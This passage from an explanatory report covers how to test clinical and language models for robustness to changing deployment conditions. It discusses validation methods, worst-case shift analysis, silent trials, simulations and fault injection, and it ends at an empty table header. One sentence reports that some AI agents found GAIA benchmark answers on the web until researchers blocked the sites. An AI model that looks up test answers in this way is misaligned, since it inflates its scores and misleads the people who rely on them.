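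The application's prompt also affects how many answers flip when the model changes. When Gemini 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the flip rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another that used a detailed rubric. Some of these flips may come from ordinary variation between runs, so a team should first run the old model twice on the same inputs and count how often its answers flip.

Few developers seem to compare the old and new models systematically, as only 4.5% of the changes that Kim found mention a set of tests for doing so. Preparing these tests can save time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model the first time, but a couple of weeks once it had a systematic procedure and a set of tests. A hospital could avoid forced replacements by running a model with public parameters on its own computers,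 but the smaller models that best suit this were 8.7 points less accurate than their larger counterparts in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study.

### Are more capable models steadier?

Several results suggest that stronger models are more robust. Their performance fell less in the study by Bedi and colleagues, and they also coped better with harder questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal moved from MedQA to MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for exam preparation, the six larger models lost 7.7 points on average and the six smaller ones lost 12.3. In Princeton's GAIA results, the five most accurate agents kept an average of 88% of their accuracy after rewording, while the five least accurate kept 77%.

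But there are many exceptions. On tasks with a false premise, Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 fell from 96% to 65%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 89% to 72%. GPT-5.6's higher starting accuracy can't fully explain its larger drop, because it also ended up below Claude Opus 5. The older GPT-5.5 fell from 95% to 74%.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models can predict the output of a short computer program. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original inputs. When the researchers altered the inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about a fifth, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall.

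Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate on clean text with and without its thinking mode. With simulated keyboard errors, its accuracy in thinking mode fell by 14.7 points, the largest drop of any leading model in the study, although the test had only 100 items.

Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose 19 points, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's consistency was just 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. They accept that a perfect model would also be perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect on these tasks.

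A more capable model is therefore a reasonable first choice, but its accuracy under normal conditions poorly predicts how far that accuracy will fall under a particular stressor.

### Why a drop on a test need not mean a drop in use

A change that sharply lowers scores in a test may be rare in practice. If typing errors lower a model's score by 14.7 points and 14% of requests contain them, the average loss is only about 2 points. This calculation is crude because the test with keyboard errors did not use real health searches, and a rare error can still be dangerous. A person can also ask a follow-up question or notice a strange answer, which most of these tests don't allow.

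Some altered questions also measure a different skill. Doctors don't choose from four options, so free-text questions are closer to practice than the original exam. But without the options, a question may have several defensible answers, and a judge that accepts only the official one will overstate the drop in accuracy.

Other drops show that the original score was too high. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 66.3% on questions that required a medical image and 37.7% without the images, although guessing would have scored about 20%. Part of its score must have come from clues in the text. The Princeton team also found that some agents were finding GAIA's answers on the web, and blocked the sites. A model that loses such clues in use will perform worse than its test score from the first day, even if its working conditions never change afterwards.

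For the same reason, a steady exam score doesn't guarantee good results in practice. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks drawn from real clinical records. Even leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached only about 60%, and some models with extra medical training did worse than the general models they came from, despite better exam results. Performance also varied by stage of diagnosis in a study described in Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. The 21 models tested named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses to test for.

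## What can tests on existing data reveal before deployment?

Before a hospital deploys a model, old records are usually the only evidence of how the model will perform. A tester can select, alter or reweight those records to imitate a change in the deployment environment. Tests range in strength from checking the model under its training conditions to searching for the plausible change that would harm its performance most.

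### New patients, later years and other hospitals

In a random held-out test, developers set aside a random share of patients, perhaps a fifth, train the model on the rest and measure its performance on those they set aside. This shows whether the model has learned patterns that hold for new patients or has only memorised its training data. It can't show how the model copes with change, because both groups' records come from the same wards, software and years. It can also overstate the model's performance, as it did for the random forest trained on Boston's intensive-care records.

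In temporal validation, developers train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones from the same place. This shows whether the model would have kept working through the changes of those years. A hospital can repeat the test with several cut-off dates and report the worst period as well as the average. But the test misses any change that had not yet happened. If researchers had stopped testing the Boston models in 2007, they would not have seen how the new record system of 2008 affected them. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed had all been through internal or temporal validation before their calibration declined.

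External validation tests a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 included such a test, although the share rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022. After an adjustment for chance variation, the AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital. About half of the models lost more than 0.05 and the worst lost 0.391, but 5.5% gained more than 0.05. A large gain probably means the new hospital's patients were easier to rank. Two public American databases, one of them the Boston records, appeared in 83% of the studies with external validation, so the average may not hold for hospitals elsewhere.

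External validation can reveal that something differs between hospitals without revealing what. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization* found that models for patients with mood or psychotic disorders generally did worse at other sites than at their own. Reweighting the data to correct for differences in the patients' recorded characteristics barely helped. A different patient mix, P(X), therefore probably explains little of the loss, and patients with similar records may have had different risks at different sites.

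External validation should test calibration as well as ranking. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports that a model kept a relatively good AUROC on new data, but its predicted risks were consistently too high or too low because dengue was more common in some datasets than in others. A simple correction often fixed this, but it required knowing how common dengue was in the new data.

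A hospital considering buying a model should prefer a test on its own past records to one on another hospital's, because its own records reflect its patients and practices. They won't reflect changes that happen later.

### Subgroups

A model can perform well on average but badly for one group of patients. In a subgroup test, the tester divides the records by age, ward, scanner or some other characteristic and measures performance in each group. This shows which patients the model works badly for now and gives an idea of how overall performance would change if the mix of patients did.

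*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is built on images of varying quality but then used mostly by hospitals with poorer images. Its overall accuracy would fall even if its accuracy on each type of image stayed the same. The paper shows that statistical tests can detect such a change in the mix of images, using images of tissue samples and retinas.

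Subgroup tests miss any characteristic that nobody recorded or thought to check, such as the difference in X-ray equipment between departments at Mount Sinai. They are also imprecise for small subgroups. If a model catches 8 of the 10 true cases in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. A tester who checks 20 subgroups of that size will probably find one that looks bad by chance.

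### Removed and delayed inputs

A tester can also damage old records on purpose and see how much worse the predictions become. This shows how much the model depends on a particular input arriving on time, or at all.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains how to reproduce several common faults in records with known outcomes. The method is for models already in use, and the main example is a music-streaming service, but a hospital could run the same tests before deployment.

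- For a missing field, the tester deletes the value from some records and fills the gap in the same way as the live software.
- For a failed connection between two databases, the tester deletes every field that the connection supplies, all in the same records.
- For a failed update, the tester replaces current values with those from an older copy of the data.
- For a delay, the tester cuts each patient's history short and recalculates the inputs.

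Suppose data reach the ward model 40 minutes late. For a prediction at 14:15, the tester removes everything that happened after 13:35.

Leest and colleagues stress that the size of a fault is a poor predictor of the damage it does. A model may lose little accuracy when a whole table is missing, yet lose much of it when one important input is slightly out of date. A hospital that knows beforehand which faults do the most damage can decide which data feeds need a backup.

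These tests are limited because the tester has to guess which records a real fault would affect. Deleting respiratory rates at random imitates a faulty connection fairly well, but it poorly imitates a short-staffed ward, where nurses may skip counting breaths mainly for patients who look well. The test also doesn't capture how people react to missing data. For example, a doctor who is missing a laboratory result might examine the patient instead.

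### Simulated image corruption

Testers can add noise, blur or other damage to labeled pictures and measure how fast an image model's accuracy falls. ImageNet-C is a standard set of everyday photographs corrupted in this way.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, but their accuracy varied many times more on photographs with some kinds of corruption.

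Simulated corruption is easy to produce, but it may not resemble what happens in a hospital. Tests with noise and blur would not have exposed the problem at Mount Sinai, where one department's images had inverted colours. Heavy blur can also erase the signs of disease. A drop in accuracy then does not indicate a flaw in the model, because a doctor could not make the diagnosis either. Real images from an unfamiliar scanner are better evidence if the hospital can get them.

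### Searching for the worst plausible shift

Worst-case analysis searches a range of changes for the one that raises the model's average loss the most. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The search can find a damaging change that a tester might miss by trying one change at a time.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this using data from a single hospital. The tester first divides the variables into three sets. W contains the variables whose distribution may change, and Z those whose distribution must stay the same. V contains everything else. The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

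P(V, W, Z) = P(Z) × P(W given Z) × P(V given W, Z)

Only the middle factor is allowed to change. To study a change in how doctors order a blood test, the tester would let W be whether a doctor ordered the test, let Z be the patient's age, sex and disease status, and include the test result in V. The search then covers different ordering habits for the same kinds of patient. If all the inputs could vary freely, the search might select an unusually old or young group of patients, and the result could reflect their ages rather than a change in ordering habits.

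The change also needs a limit, or the search will find an absurd one. Subbaswamy and colleagues set the limit by choosing a share of the records, written 1 − α. The search keeps that share of each kind of patient and chooses the records with the highest expected loss:

worst-case loss = the largest possible value of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / (1 − α)

Here μ(W, Z) is the average loss for records with those values of W and Z, and h(W, Z) is the fraction of those records that the search keeps. The average of h must equal 1 − α for every value of Z, so that the mix of patients stays the same. Among patients of a given kind, an ordering habit can become at most twice as common if 1 − α is a half, and at most four times as common if it is a quarter.

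### A worked example

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.80 for true cases with a blood result and 0.50 for those without one. Let a be the share of true cases for whom the result is available:

sensitivity = a × 0.80 + (1 − a) × 0.50

| Result available | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of true cases | 0.72 + 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.48 + 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.32 + 0.30 | 0.62 |

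In the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, W is the availability of the result, Z is whether the patient is a true case, and the loss is a missed case. If availability falls from 90% to 60%, missing results become four times as common, which corresponds to keeping a quarter of the true cases. If it falls to 40%, they become six times as common, which corresponds to keeping a sixth. If the hospital is confident that availability will never fall below 40%, the worst possible sensitivity is 0.62. The model therefore fails the test if the minimum acceptable sensitivity is 0.65, although it would pass if the lowest expected availability were 60%.

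The calculation assumes that sensitivity within each group stays fixed at 0.80 and 0.50, which may be wrong. The 10% of cases who originally had no result may have been so hard to recognise that no doctor ordered the test. If a laboratory fault then removes results at random, the patients who lose them will include cases that are easier to recognise. If the model still caught 65% of the cases who lost their results, sensitivity would be 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.50, which is about 0.73 rather than 0.68. It could also be lower than 0.68 if the model has learned to associate a missing result with good health. A tester can measure the effect by deleting the result from the records of patients who had one.

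Each true case belongs to one group or the other, so the overall sensitivity is the average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by their shares of the cases. The AUROC can't be averaged this way because it is calculated from pairs of one case and one non-case, and in many pairs only one of the two patients has a result. It therefore also depends on how many non-cases have a result. The invented figures below assume that 30% of them do.

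| Pair | AUROC for such pairs | Share of pairs if 90% of cases have a result | Share if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a result | 0.85 | 27% | 18% |
| Only the case has one | 0.95 | 63% | 42% |
| Only the non-case has one | 0.47 | 3% | 12% |
| Neither has one | 0.70 | 7% | 28% |
| **AUROC for all pairs** | | **0.89** | **0.80** |

The AUROC is 0.85 among patients with a test result and 0.70 among those without. Before any shift, it is 0.89 overall, which is higher than any average of the two. Most of the model's apparent skill comes from pairs in which the case has a result and the non-case does not, so the model is partly ranking patients by whether a doctor ordered the test. To find the AUROC under a shift, a tester has to reweight cases and non-cases separately and recalculate it from all the pairs.

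### How large a change is plausible?

The answer depends heavily on the limit. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a simulation in which half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model is right 75% of the time, partly because it treats untested patients as healthy.

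Thams and colleagues consider only changes that add a number, δ, to the log-odds that a doctor orders the test. In the worked example above, δ is about −1.8 if availability falls from 90% to 60%, and about −2.6 if it falls from 90% to 40%. They can also control what kind of change the search considers by using separate values of δ for sick and healthy patients.

| Changes in testing that the search may consider | Worst case | Accuracy |
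|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% |
| Any change | Doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any overall change, but a limited change in the gap between sick and healthy | Doctors test nobody | 50% |
| The same δ for everyone, with at most 20 points less testing | Doctors test 30% of patients instead of 50% | 69% |

No hospital would test only its healthy patients, so the 16% figure is useless as a warning. Thams and colleagues suggest that analysts show each worst case to doctors, tighten the limits on the search if the doctors find it unrealistic, and search again. This is sensible, but people could also keep tightening the limits until the model passes. A hospital could guard against that by recording each change it rules out and why.

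They also point out that limiting the change by a share of records can allow absurd cases. In their simulation, any share below 27% allows a case in which doctors test only the healthy. They see the two methods as complementary. Choosing a share takes less work because the tester doesn't need to describe the form of the change, while δ gives more control.

Once the tester has set the limits, the simplest way to estimate performance under a given shift is to reweight the records. In the worked example, if availability falls from 90% to 60%, each case without a result gets a weight of four and each case with a result gets a weight of two-thirds. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few records carry most of the weight. With 50 true cases, only five would lack a result, and those five would carry 40% of the total weight.

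Searching many possible changes at once makes this worse, because the search tends to pick a shift that looks bad only by chance. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues therefore use an approximation that needs no weights. It estimates how steeply the loss rises as δ moves away from zero, and how quickly that slope changes. They tried it on a model that classifies faces by gender, allowing 31 features of the population to change, such as how many young women wear lipstick. Among shifts within a modest size limit, the worst they found cut accuracy from about 91% to 87%. In one test, they drew 400 shifts of the same size at random, and none did as much damage as the one the search found, so trying only a few random shifts would have made the model look more robust than it was.

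Neither method can evaluate conditions that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. If every patient in the records has a blood result, reweighting can't show how the model would perform without one, so the tester has to delete results instead. The result covers only the changes that the tester included, as with any list of stressors.

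### Did the worst-case estimate match another hospital?

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis in emergency patients. They developed the model at one hospital, where doctors ordered the relevant tests for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients, but its doctors ordered the tests for 23%. Using only the first hospital's records, they estimated the model's accuracy under the worst shift in test ordering that would raise the rate to 23%. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to that estimate.

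This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of hospitals. The researchers also knew the second hospital's testing rate when they chose which estimate to compare. They showed that the method could estimate the loss of accuracy from a known change, but not that anyone could have predicted the change. Accuracy is also a weak measure here. Only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been about 98% accurate.

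The analysis was more useful for showing when the model would perform poorly. The model's accuracy fell as test orders became less closely linked to sepsis, as they would at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively. The lactate order set in the earlier example would have this effect. Even so, doubling the testing rate did little harm, and the model still outperformed qSOFA even on its worst cases. qSOFA is a simple score that many hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

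### Models that are equal in testing but not in use

Developers often pick the model with the best held-out score, but many models may score almost the same and still behave differently when the deployment environment changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the test don't contain enough information to single out one of these models, so which one developers get depends on chance.

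Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three types of neural network and trained each with five sets of random starting values. On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The researchers then shifted the time of day in every record and removed most blood tests outside a basic set. The scores fell and spread further apart. These changes to the records also altered the alert decisions of two versions that differed only in their starting values, but mostly for different patients.

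If a hospital had chosen among these versions by held-out score, chance would have determined how much its model relied on the timing and choice of blood tests. Some of this reliance was unnecessary, since a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test in a preliminary experiment.

A similar problem appeared in ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera type than in the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

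A model's performance on one stress test may also be a poor predictor of its performance on another. The researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but their results on one stress test were usually only weakly related to their results on another. A ward model that performs well without lactate measurements could still fail when its data arrive late.

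These models are small and old by today's standards, so the exact differences may not carry over to newer ones. But the experiments give a hospital good reason to repeat its stress tests after each retraining, because a retrained model can match the old one on the held-out test and still have a new weakness.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital considering a model may have plenty of recent patient records but no reliable outcomes to check the predictions against. Several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy without those outcomes. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) explains that they all need assumptions about how the new data differs from the old, because the problem has no definite answer if the data can differ in any way at all. With suitable assumptions, the method it proposes estimated error 30–70% better than earlier methods across several kinds of shift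 in the data.

Testers often assume that only the mix of patients, P(X), has changed. They then give more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones and calculate the model's performance from the old patients' known outcomes. Another method, optimal transport, assumes instead that the patients are the same and only their records have changed. It pairs each new record with a similar old one and uses the old record's outcome.

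Leest and colleagues compared the two on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one scenario, customers actually used the service less. In another, a software fault set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

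| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity (software fault) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true but was worse than doing nothing when it was false. When both changes happened together, both methods were worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. You can't tell from the inputs alone which method to use, because a customer with zero recorded activity looks the same whether the zero is real or caused by a fault. Leest and colleagues therefore use the software's logs to find which records a fault has affected. They reproduce the fault in the old data, reweight for the change in customers, and then measure performance. This generally gave better estimates than correcting for only the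 fault or only the change in customers.

Hospital records also often lack outcomes for patients whom doctors chose not to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method that corrects for both these missing outcomes and a different patient mix. Suppose a certain kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital tested only half of such patients. Each tested patient of that kind then gets a weight of four, which is two for the patient mix multiplied by two for the missing outcomes. The method also predicts the model's loss for each kind of patient, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the weights. In experiments on intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the model's true performance than those from methods that corrected for only one of the problems.

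It still assumes that patients with the same record face the same risk at both hospitals, and that the decision to test depended only on information in the record. The available data can't confirm either. The second assumption seems doubtful on a ward, where a doctor may order a test just because a patient looks unwell.

Other methods estimate a model's performance from its own confidence, but a model can become confidently wrong when conditions change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, more general model and checks how well the two agree. This improved the estimates on a range of datasets, though it would presumably fail if both models made the same mistake.

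Choosing the best of several models is easier than estimating how accurate each one is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a method that ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using outcomes from those hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.943, which for six models means the method only swapped two models that were next to each other in the true ranking. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which model to try first, but would still not know whether that model was good enough to use.

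## What do silent trials, simulations and deliberate faults add?

Stored hospital records include results that arrived late, and staff have already corrected most of the mistakes in them. A live model has to work without those late results and corrections. A hospital can test how well it does so by running it on live data without showing anyone the output, simulating the ward around it, or breaking its data feeds on purpose.

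### What stored records leave out

Developers usually train a model on a research database, but in use the model reads a different one, so someone has to match the fields between the two. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) carefully matched the fields at Stanford for a model that predicts the result of a genetic test for blood cancers, but the live inputs still differed from the stored ones. Then an update to the record software changed the names of medications partway through the study. Despite these differences, the model seems to have performed about as well on live data (AUROC 0.77) as on stored data (0.76). However, the 95% confidence interval for the live figure ran from 0.66 to 0.87, so the study could have missed a sizeable drop in performance.

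The team also found that a nurse or another staff member usually ordered the test, rather than the specialist in charge of the patient, so an alert shown at the time of ordering would often have reached the wrong person.

Stored records can show how many alerts a model would have produced, but not what staff would have done about them. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) describes a hospital's earlier pop-up warning for sepsis, which appeared more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of these warnings.

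Workload is a related problem. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff using the revised Epic sepsis model would have to investigate 24 high scores at Emory, and 69 at Michigan, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. Whether a ward has time for 69 investigations depends on its staffing, which isn't in the patients' records.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a frozen model on live data and hides its output from the people who would act on it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, note that researchers also call this a shadow trial. They see the lack of local evidence about performance and safety as a major gap in medical AI. A careful silent trial has five steps:

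1. Engineers connect the model to the live data. At Stanford, each order for the genetic test set off a hidden alert in the record system, which prompted other software to collect the patient's data and run the model.
2. The software saves every prediction with a copy of its inputs and the time each input arrived. Only the research team can see them.
3. Some weeks later, the team extracts the same patients' records from the research database and compares the two versions field by field. This reveals inputs that arrive late, go missing or have a different meaning.
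4. After the label lag, the team scores the predictions against the outcomes.
5. The team applies a decision rule that it wrote down before the trial began.

For the ward model, the rule might be to go ahead if the model catches at least 45% of deteriorations, raises no more than ten alerts per ward per day, and has a calibration slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The rule should also state how long the trial will last, so that nobody can end it early when the results happen to look good.

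Silent trials can uncover failures that would otherwise reach patients. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

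### A trial in which the worse model won

University College London Hospitals wanted to predict how many intensive-care beds it would need each day after planned operations. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built from 38,656 past operations. The smaller one used 31 routine inputs, such as age, laboratory results and the planned length of the operation. The larger one used 38, including information from booking forms and pre-surgery assessments. Both estimate each patient's probability of going to intensive care, which the hospital can combine across patients into a forecast.

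The researchers then ran both models silently for three weeks in 2024, covering 710 operations. They compared them with the hospital's existing method, which counts the beds staff have requested in the record system. The table gives the root mean square error of each method's one-day-ahead forecasts, a measure of typical error in beds that gives extra weight to large misses.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
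|---|---|---|---|
| **Stored records** | | | |
| Bed requests | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Smaller model | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Larger model | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| **Silent trial** | | | |
| Bed requests | 1.64 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Smaller model | 1.28 | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| Larger model | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 |

On stored records, the existing method was the most accurate at every site, so the hospital would have had no reason to adopt either model. In the silent trial, the smaller model was the most accurate at sites A and C, which handle 72% of the operations.

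The main reason seems to be that staff fill in some fields late. The booking and assessment fields were 85–95% complete in the stored records but only 45–55% complete in the live data. The stored records therefore gave the existing method and the larger model information that neither would have had the day before surgery. Laboratory results and details of the operation were about equally complete in both, which protected the smaller model.

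The stored and live data came from different patients, so a change in how staff filled in the forms could also have contributed. Extracting the same 710 patients' records again a few months later would have settled this. Three weeks is too short to be sure which of the two models is better, and Hunter and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals for the forecast errors. But the rise in the existing method's error at site C, from 0.39 beds to 1.16, is hard to dismiss.

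This trial also shows why a team should choose its measure in advance. The smaller model gave the best forecast of total beds at two sites, but it identified only 39% of the individual patients who went to intensive care, compared with 61% for the bed requests. A team that chose its measure afterwards could have justified either method. The trial had only 81 admissions to intensive care, so the confidence interval for that 39% was wide, from 29% to 49%. Halving its width would have required about four times as many admissions, or roughly three months instead of three weeks.

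A fixed rule also helps when a new model and the current method make different kinds of mistakes. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a live test on 2,625 patients, 86 of whom deteriorated. The model's amber alert caught 20% of the deteriorations, and 45% of its alerts were correct. NEWS2, a score that hospitals calculate from patients' vital signs, caught 38% at a threshold of 7, but 16% of its alerts were correct. To judge which is better, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more deterioration.

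### How common are silent trials?

According to *STEP* (2026), a review led by Adelaide University found 75 published silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that their methods varied enormously. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. A hospital that hears a product has "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask which measures the trial used, how long it lasted and whether anyone compared the live inputs with the stored ones.

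Hospitals have also run silent trials of newer kinds of AI. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested a system that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system processed 884 notes silently between May and July 2025 and did somewhat worse than on stored notes. It agreed with human reviewers about the severity of side effects in 62% of notes. The researchers attribute the lower performance to changes in the patients and in how staff wrote notes.

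### The blind spot

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the system's output, so its alerts can't distort the measured accuracy by preventing the events they predict or prompting extra diagnoses. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether staff would trust the alerts, ignore them or stop checking patients themselves.

An accurate model may not change doctors' decisions. When the Stanford model disagreed with a doctor, Kim and colleagues asked other specialists to give an estimate before and after seeing the model's. The specialists changed their estimate in only 20% of these cases, and never from one side of 50% to the other. The model ranked patients about as well as the doctors who ordered the tests, so a silent trial alone would have made it look more useful than it was likely to be.

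### Simulating a ward

A simulation can vary things that a hospital can't easily change for a test, such as the number of staff. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis alerts using records from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift. A patient with no alert has a 10% chance of prompting a check, for example because another clinician asks for one. An alert raises the chance to 60%. If there isn't time for every check, the assistant checks a random selection of those patients.

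The number of checks prompted is therefore 20 plus half the number of patients flagged. The share of sepsis patients whom the assistant reaches is

(0.1 + 0.5 × sensitivity) × the share of prompted checks that fit into the shift

The table compares two thresholds. Flagging the 40 patients with the highest scores gives a sensitivity of 66% and prompts 40 checks, while flagging the top 80 gives a sensitivity of 78% and prompts 60 checks.

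| Checks possible in a shift | Sepsis patients reached if 40 are flagged | Sepsis patients reached if 80 are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 16% |
| 40 | 43% | 33% |
| 60 | 43% | 49% |

Flagging 80 patients catches more sepsis cases than flagging 40, but it helps fewer patients unless the assistant has time for about 60 checks. With less time, the assistant spends too many checks on false alarms, while with more time, flagging only 40 patients leaves part of the shift unused. A threshold that suits a fully staffed ward can therefore work poorly when a colleague is ill, even if the model and the patients stay the same. Chan and colleagues varied the capacity from 10 to 100 checks and found that fixed thresholds reached up to 40% fewer sepsis patients than the best threshold for each level of staffing.

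They also compared the revised Epic model, which had an AUROC of 0.826, with one they had trained themselves, which had 0.806. When the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, their own model reached 13% more sepsis patients on average, despite its lower AUROC. With so few checks, only the highest scores matter, and their model was better at ranking those. The AUROC also reflects how well a model ranks patients whom nobody would have time to see.

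The 10% and 60% in this simulation came from discussions with a clinician at the hospital system, not from measurements. The simulation also keeps the 60% fixed however many alerts the assistant receives, although staff tend to accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Including this decline would probably make flagging 80 patients look even worse.

### Several models in one queue

Simulations can also show how models affect each other. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radiologist who reads brain scans while AI devices move suspicious ones to the front of the queue. The researchers work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

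In a moderately busy clinic, a device that looked for blocked arteries shortened the wait for patients who had them but lengthened it for patients with subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. The benefit peaked when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blockage, and patients with bleeding then waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. When the device flagged more scans than that, the benefit shrank and the extra wait for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes.

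Adding a second device for subdural haemorrhage shortened waits for patients with that condition too, with little effect on patients with blocked arteries. But patients with an urgent condition that neither device is designed to detect can wait much longer. The devices don't make the radiologist read faster, so they can only shift waiting time from some patients to others. Testing each device separately would not reveal these delays, because an accurate device can still delay other patients' diagnoses.

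Simulated waiting times depend on data that hospital records often lack. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from a large public database how patients' conditions develop. The database contained no queue logs or staff rosters, so the researchers took arrival rates, treatment times and capacity from published ranges and invented scenarios. They applied the same assumptions to every policy they compared, so the differences between policies are more trustworthy than the waiting times themselves. The simulator also can't estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. A hospital could improve on this by using alerts from its own silent trial and timing how long staff take to answer them.

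### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering is the planned injection of faults into software to test how well it handles them. The best-known example is Netflix's "Simian Army". Flowerday and colleagues describe it as a set of tools that deliberately caused failures to expose hidden dependencies between services.

A hospital should inject faults into a test copy of its system, because a missing alert could kill a patient, while a film that stops playing does little harm. Burton and colleagues include a similar argument from an engineer at Keysight Technologies, who recommends simulating an autonomous system's surroundings to test it in scenarios too dangerous or expensive to stage in reality.

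The copy should contain the data feed, the model, the alert screen and the monitoring software, but no connection to the live records or to staff pagers. The team then replays a month of recorded messages, with patients' names removed, at their original times. Since the outcomes for that month are already known, there is no label lag. The team injects one fault at a time:

- To delay a feed, it holds back every laboratory result for two hours.
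- To drop a field, it removes the respiratory rate from every message.
- To change a unit, it converts lactate from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre without changing the label, so that a result of 2 becomes 18.

Sending faults such as missing inputs through a working copy of the system shows how much accuracy is lost, how long the monitoring software or on-call staff take to notice, and whether they can switch to a fallback, such as a paper early-warning score. Deleting inputs from stored records would show only the loss of accuracy.

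In the invented results below, 280 patients deteriorate during the 28-day replay.

| Fault | Deteriorations with an alert | Alerts per day | Time until someone notices | Extra deteriorations missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
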